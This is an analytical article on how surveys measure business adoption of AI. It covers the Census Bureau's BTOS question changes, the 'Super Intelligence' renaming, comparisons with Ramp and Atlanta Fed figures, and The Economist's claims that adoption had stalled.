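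Some of the blog's own checks are no better. It counters The Economist's flat figure for daily use with a rise in weekly use from 36.1% to 46.9%, but those numbers appear to include use at home, because weekly use for work was still only 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026. It also notes that the Ramp rate had more than doubled in many industries since October 2024, but that is compatible with the pattern The Economist had described, a surge in early 2025 followed by a plateau. Despite these objections, Pixel Envy's writer found a plateau plausible, reasoning that there is a limit to the work one can hand to something like an intern.

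The Economist acknowledged that most other estimates of adoption were above 10%, that the Census question might be too restrictive, and that employees might report more use than their bosses do. It replied with much the same argument as in 2024, that official surveys reach a more representative range of businesses. That argument does not answer doubts about the question. In Brookings' *Why is the U.S. outpacing European countries in AI adoption?* (2026), Alexander Bick, one of the economists behind the RPS, attributes the gap between firm and worker surveys mainly to the question, because using AI to produce goods and services is "a very narrow use case".

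The Economist also allowed that technologies spread in fits and starts. American households bought computers more slowly in the late 1980s, before computers became ubiquitous in the 1990s. It expected organisations to get better at using AI and the models to improve. But it concluded that the pay-off would come later, less evenly and at greater cost than the investment boom implied, and that there would not be enough revenue to justify investing $5 trillion until adoption accelerated rapidly.

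That last step overstates the role of adoption. Revenue had to grow thirteenfold, from $50 billion to $650 billion. If 40% of firms were already paying, as in Ramp's index, signing up all the rest would multiply the number of customers by only two and a half, and the average customer would still have to spend about five times as much. The BTOS leaves more room for new customers, but most of the firms it counts as non-users are tiny. Either way, much of the money would have to come from existing customers spending more, and none of the four series measures spending.

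## The changed Census question and the figures since

When The Economist reported on 26 November 2025 that AI use was stalling, the Census Bureau had already replaced the question behind the headline figure. The Economist used BTOS results published on 20 November, which were still based on the production wording. On 17 November the bureau had begun asking a broader question, whether a business had used AI "in any of its business functions", and it announced the change on 3 December. The first reading was 17.3%, compared with about 10% in September under the old wording.

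### Why the bureau changed the question

The Census Bureau had tested its questions in interviews. Its *Cognitive Interviewing Protocol* (2024), a draft script, called for respondents to read out their answers and for interviewers to ask what they thought each question meant. One question was about using AI to produce goods or provide services. The next listed 14 business functions, from finance to legal compliance, and asked which used AI. If a respondent answered no to the first question but ticked "human resources" on the second, the first had missed a use of AI.

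Ramp quotes the bureau's explanation of the change. Some respondents did not see their business as a producer of goods or services, so they thought the question did not apply to them. Others answered no but then described using AI in hiring, accounting, project management or research, or as part of software they already had.

Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, had argued for nearly a year that the official figure was too low. Kharazian called the old phrase "confusing econ-speak" and objected that it left out finance, sales and customer service, where firms use AI heavily. Ramp has an interest in the dispute because it publishes a rival index with a much higher rate, but the bureau's interviews support both complaints.

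Kharazian was wrong, however, to say that the official rate had "refused to budge", since it had risen from 3.7% to about 10% in two years. The wording also explains only a small part of the gap between the two measures. Ramp's index stood at 46.6% in December 2025, almost 37 points above the last BTOS readings under the old wording, and the new question narrowed that gap by about eight points.

A Census economist who worked on the survey told Kharazian that changing the question meant starting again and losing the ability to track growth since 2023. Asking half the sample each version for a few months would have let statisticians link the two series, though with noisier estimates during those months.

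Another objection is that the new wording counts lighter uses of AI. Kharazian replies that a huge share of American work happens in the back office and that AI's effect on productivity will probably start there. That is a good reason to count accounting and marketing, but it does not answer the objection about light use. However, the old wording set no minimum level of use either.

New data also confirmed that the old question had measured AI use in production poorly. From November 2025 to February 2026 the bureau ran a second supplement with more detailed questions about AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), its working paper on the results, found that 18% of firms used AI. Of the firms using AI, 52% used it in sales and marketing, 45% in strategy and business development, and 41% in IT. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in a poster of the same name, put production among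 the least common functions. So at most 41% of users, or about 7% of all firms, used AI in production, yet about 10% had answered yes to the production question that autumn.

### The full series

The table gives selected BTOS adoption rates, all firm-weighted. The wording changed twice, so the series is really three series.

| Wording | Period | Adoption rate |
|---|---|---|
| Production | September 2023 | 3.7% |
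| Production | February 2024 | 5.4% |
| Production | September 2025 | about 10% |
| **Break: question broadened** | | |
| Business-function | Fortnight to 16 November 2025 | 17.3% |
| Business-function | Fortnight to 19 April 2026 | 19.8% |
| Business-function | Fortnight to 4 October 2026 | 24.6% |
| **Break: "Super Intelligence"** | | |
| Super Intelligence | Fortnight to 18 October 2026 | 24.2% |
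| Super Intelligence | Fortnight to 1 November 2026 | 25.0% |

The later figures come from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a table of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied. It dates each figure by the end of the two weeks the question covers. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) uses the end of collection, two weeks later, so it dates the 19.8% rate to 3 May.

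Comparisons within one wording are sound, especially between six-survey averages, which include each of the six groups of firms once. The average adoption rate rose from 17.9% in the first six surveys under the business-function wording to 23.3% in the last six, 36 weeks later. That is an annual rate of nearly 8 percentage points, compared with 3.9 points in the year to September 2025 under the old wording. In proportional terms, though, adoption grew at an annual rate of about 47%, compared with 68% before. It would therefore be misleading to say simply that growth had sped up or slowed down.

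Either way, adoption kept growing. Firms had again forecast the increase fairly well. Their answers to the supplement implied a rate of 22% within six months, and the rates recorded from May to July 2026 ranged from 19.5% to 21.8%.

Figures from before and after the November 2025 change of wording are not comparable, and no simple multiplier can correct them. Allen calculates that the change raised the measured rate by 47% in professional services but by 159% in manufacturing. A likely reason is that manufacturers took "producing goods" to exclude office work, whereas most of a consultancy's work is producing a service.

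European data do not provide a usable multiplier either. The St. Louis Fed used the relationship between AI use in production and AI use for any purpose in European countries to predict that 34% of American firms were using AI for some purpose in early 2025. When the Census Bureau later asked firms directly, 17% said they were.

The old wording seems to have undercounted AI use most at large companies. In September 2025 about 12% of firms with 250 or more employees reported using AI in production. By early 2026 about 30% reported using it in some business function, according to *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026). That is two and a half times the earlier rate, while the rate for all firms had not quite doubled. The measure whose fall at large firms alarmed The Economist therefore probably missed more than half of their AI use.

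The rate for large firms reached 40.7% in October 2026. This is an average of six surveys, so the comparable national figure is 23.3%, not 24.6%. The Census Bureau found that between December 2025 and May 2026, use rose among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. The reverse was true in the autumn of 2025.

### "Super Intelligence"

The business-function wording lasted 11 months. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. Order 14434 applies to federal agencies' reports, websites and other non-statutory documents. It defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, according to Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*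 (2026).

From 19 October the BTOS asked firms about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". Officially the question still covers the same technology, but in the technology industry "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. An office manager with a chatbot subscription might reasonably hesitate to answer yes.

The bureau also changed the examples. The old question listed technologies such as machine learning and natural language processing. The new one lists uses, including customer-service agents, forecasting and pricing, which more respondents will recognise. The new examples may raise the number of yes answers while the new name lowers it, and the published rate does not show how large each effect is.

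The first reading was 0.4 points below the last under the previous wording, and the second was 0.8 points above the first. Changes of that size are common in this survey. The share of "do not know" answers may have changed more. It was 10–11% in late 2025, on Allen's figures. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that it rose to 13.9%, though nobody has established that the new name caused the rise.

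Because the bureau keeps "do not know" answers in the total, every AI user that switches to that answer lowers the measured adoption rate. If 3% of firms switched and a quarter of them were users, the rate would fall by about 0.75 percentage points, or roughly five weeks' growth. That is enough to make growth appear to pause when it hasn't, but too little to hide a strong trend.

### Why surveys still disagree

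Even with the broader question, the BTOS rate is far below most others. Allen compares it with rates from the RPS, a survey of workers, and the Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty (SBU), which covers business executives. The table also includes two figures from the Census supplement.

| Survey | What the figure counts | Rate, around the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| BTOS | Firms using AI in any business function | 18% |
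| BTOS supplement | The same, employment-weighted | 32% |
| BTOS supplement | Firms whose workers use AI in their tasks, employment-weighted | 41% |
| RPS | Workers using generative AI for their job | 41% |
| SBU | Firms using AI, employment-weighted | 78% |

The gap between the BTOS and the SBU is 60 percentage points. Weighting the BTOS by employment reduces it to 46.

Allen thinks that differences in sampling and in the unit of analysis are probably the main reason the surveys disagree. Large firms, those with 250 or more employees, make up 27% of respondents in the SBU and 2% in the BTOS. But the mix of firm sizes cannot account for the remaining 46 points. A weighted average cannot exceed the highest rate among the groups that go into it, and only about 30% of large firms in the BTOS reported using AI in early 2026. The SBU average is higher than even the employment-weighted rate of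 60–70% among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, the heaviest users.

The firms in the two samples may differ in other ways. The SBU had 1,032 responses, and companies whose executives answer a Federal Reserve survey may be better managed than others of their size. The BTOS had a response rate of only around 10% during the supplement, and neither survey can show how the firms that did not reply would have answered.

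The results also depend on who answers. SBU respondents are senior leaders, who should know more about their firms than many of the people who fill in BTOS forms. Allen doubts that this is the main cause, since anyone unsure can answer "do not know", and 10–11% did. If all of those firms had been using AI, the firm-weighted rate would have risen only to about 29%. This calculation does not account for respondents who wrongly answered no.

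A more promising explanation is that the surveys differ in how much use they count. The BTOS asks a single question about the past two weeks, and has in the past asked about substantial use. The SBU lists seven technologies, including robotics and machine learning for data processing, and counts a firm that uses any one of them. People also report things on a list that they would otherwise forget. The SBU rate is 78% overall and 54% for large language models alone (the technology behind ChatGPT), so 24 percentage points come from firms that reported only other kinds of AI.

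The Census supplement shows the same effect within one survey. Asking about workers' tasks instead of business functions raised the employment-weighted rate from 32% to 41%. Some employees evidently use AI at firms that do not regard themselves as users.

Finally, executives may feel pressure to say yes. Allen suggests that the pressure once ran the other way, because companies were nervous about the security of chatbots, but that their leaders now want to look efficient. The SBU answers give this only limited support, since executives keen to impress would presumably have claimed that AI had made their firms more productive, and hardly any did.

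Allen does not estimate how much each explanation contributes. The threshold for use probably accounts for a good part of the 46 points, because researchers find light use wherever they look for it. The figures still differed after the wording changed. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports a rate of 55.9% in Ramp's index for September, and nearly nine in ten in a McKinsey survey in which 36% of respondents worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue.

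### How much firms use AI

The Census supplement found that 57% of firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions. Among firms whose workers used generative AI, 65% limited it to three or fewer kinds of task. Writing and editing was by far the most common, at 85%. Two-thirds of users said AI only helped with tasks employees were already doing.

Only 2% of firms said that AI had reduced their employment. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, notes that about as many reported an increase and that the answers had been similar two years earlier. But among firms where AI had taken over some employees' tasks, which make up only about a tenth of users, the share saying that it had taken over "a large number" rose from 2.4% to 7.1%.

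For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in America, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of the firms used AI. The rate ranged from 59% in Australia to 78% in America, according to the NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*. The American figure comes from the same Atlanta Fed survey that Allen uses, so it does not independently confirm the high rate.

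The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. More than 90% said AI had not affected employment at their firm over the past three years, and 89% said the same of productivity. Those answers are better evidence against large changes at most firms than against small ones, because few finance directors could detect a 1% gain in sales per employee and trace it to AI.

The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years and to cut employment by 0.7%. They expected the share of firms using AI to rise only from 69% to 75%. If they are right, most of the gains will have to come from firms that already use AI. Employees in the American survey instead expected AI to raise employment by 0.5%.

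### Official figures abroad

Britain's official survey shows a faster rise than America's. The share of firms with five or more staff that use AI doubled in a year, from 16% to 32%, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026). Interviewers telephoned 3,503 businesses between January and April 2026. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about 1.5 points before allowing for weighting, so chance cannot explain the doubling.

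The level is harder to interpret because, as in America, the rate depends on the question and on which firms the survey covers. The 16% for early 2025 is lower than the 20% that The Economist had quoted from other British surveys for March 2024, although use had almost certainly not fallen.

In the European Union, the share of firms using AI rose from 8% in 2023 to 20% in 2025, according to Eurostat's survey of firms with ten or more employees. Denmark had the highest rate, at 42%. Surveys a year or more apart could easily miss a pause of a few months, so these figures do not rule one out in the autumn of 2025, but they make it unlikely that firms in general were losing interest.

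### What The Economist wrote in 2026

By February 2026 The Economist had stopped describing adoption as stalled. It relied on two surveys in which the share of workers using generative AI had risen over a year, from 31% to 41% in the RPS and from roughly 30% to 36% in the survey by Hartley and colleagues. It had used the same surveys in November, the first to show that daily use was flat and the second to show a steep fall, but it did not mention that earlier conclusion in February.

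Its argument had moved to how intensively people used AI and how much this raised output. The share of working hours in which Americans used generative AI had risen from 4.1% in late 2024 to 5.7% in mid-2025. A review of real-world studies found average productivity gains of 15–30%. Multiplying the 1.6-point rise by those gains gives 0.24–0.48 percentage points, which is close to The Economist's estimate that AI had added 0.25–0.5 percentage points to productivity growth over the past year.

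The Economist called even this "almost certainly too generous", because it assumes that workers put all the time they save to productive use. The same calculation gives a smaller boost for the following year. The FRED Blog's later figure, 6.3% of working hours, is a further rise of 0.6 points, which would add only 0.1–0.2 points to productivity growth.

The Economist gave the same explanation that Ramani and Williams had given in its pages in July 2023, that large gains come when firms reorganise around a technology. "The organisational rewiring, in other words, has barely begun," it wrote. The Census supplement, published in May, supported that claim better than anything The Economist had cited. Tabarrok reports that 64% of the firms using AI had changed nothing about their business to use it, while 15% had trained existing staff and another 15% had built new workflows.
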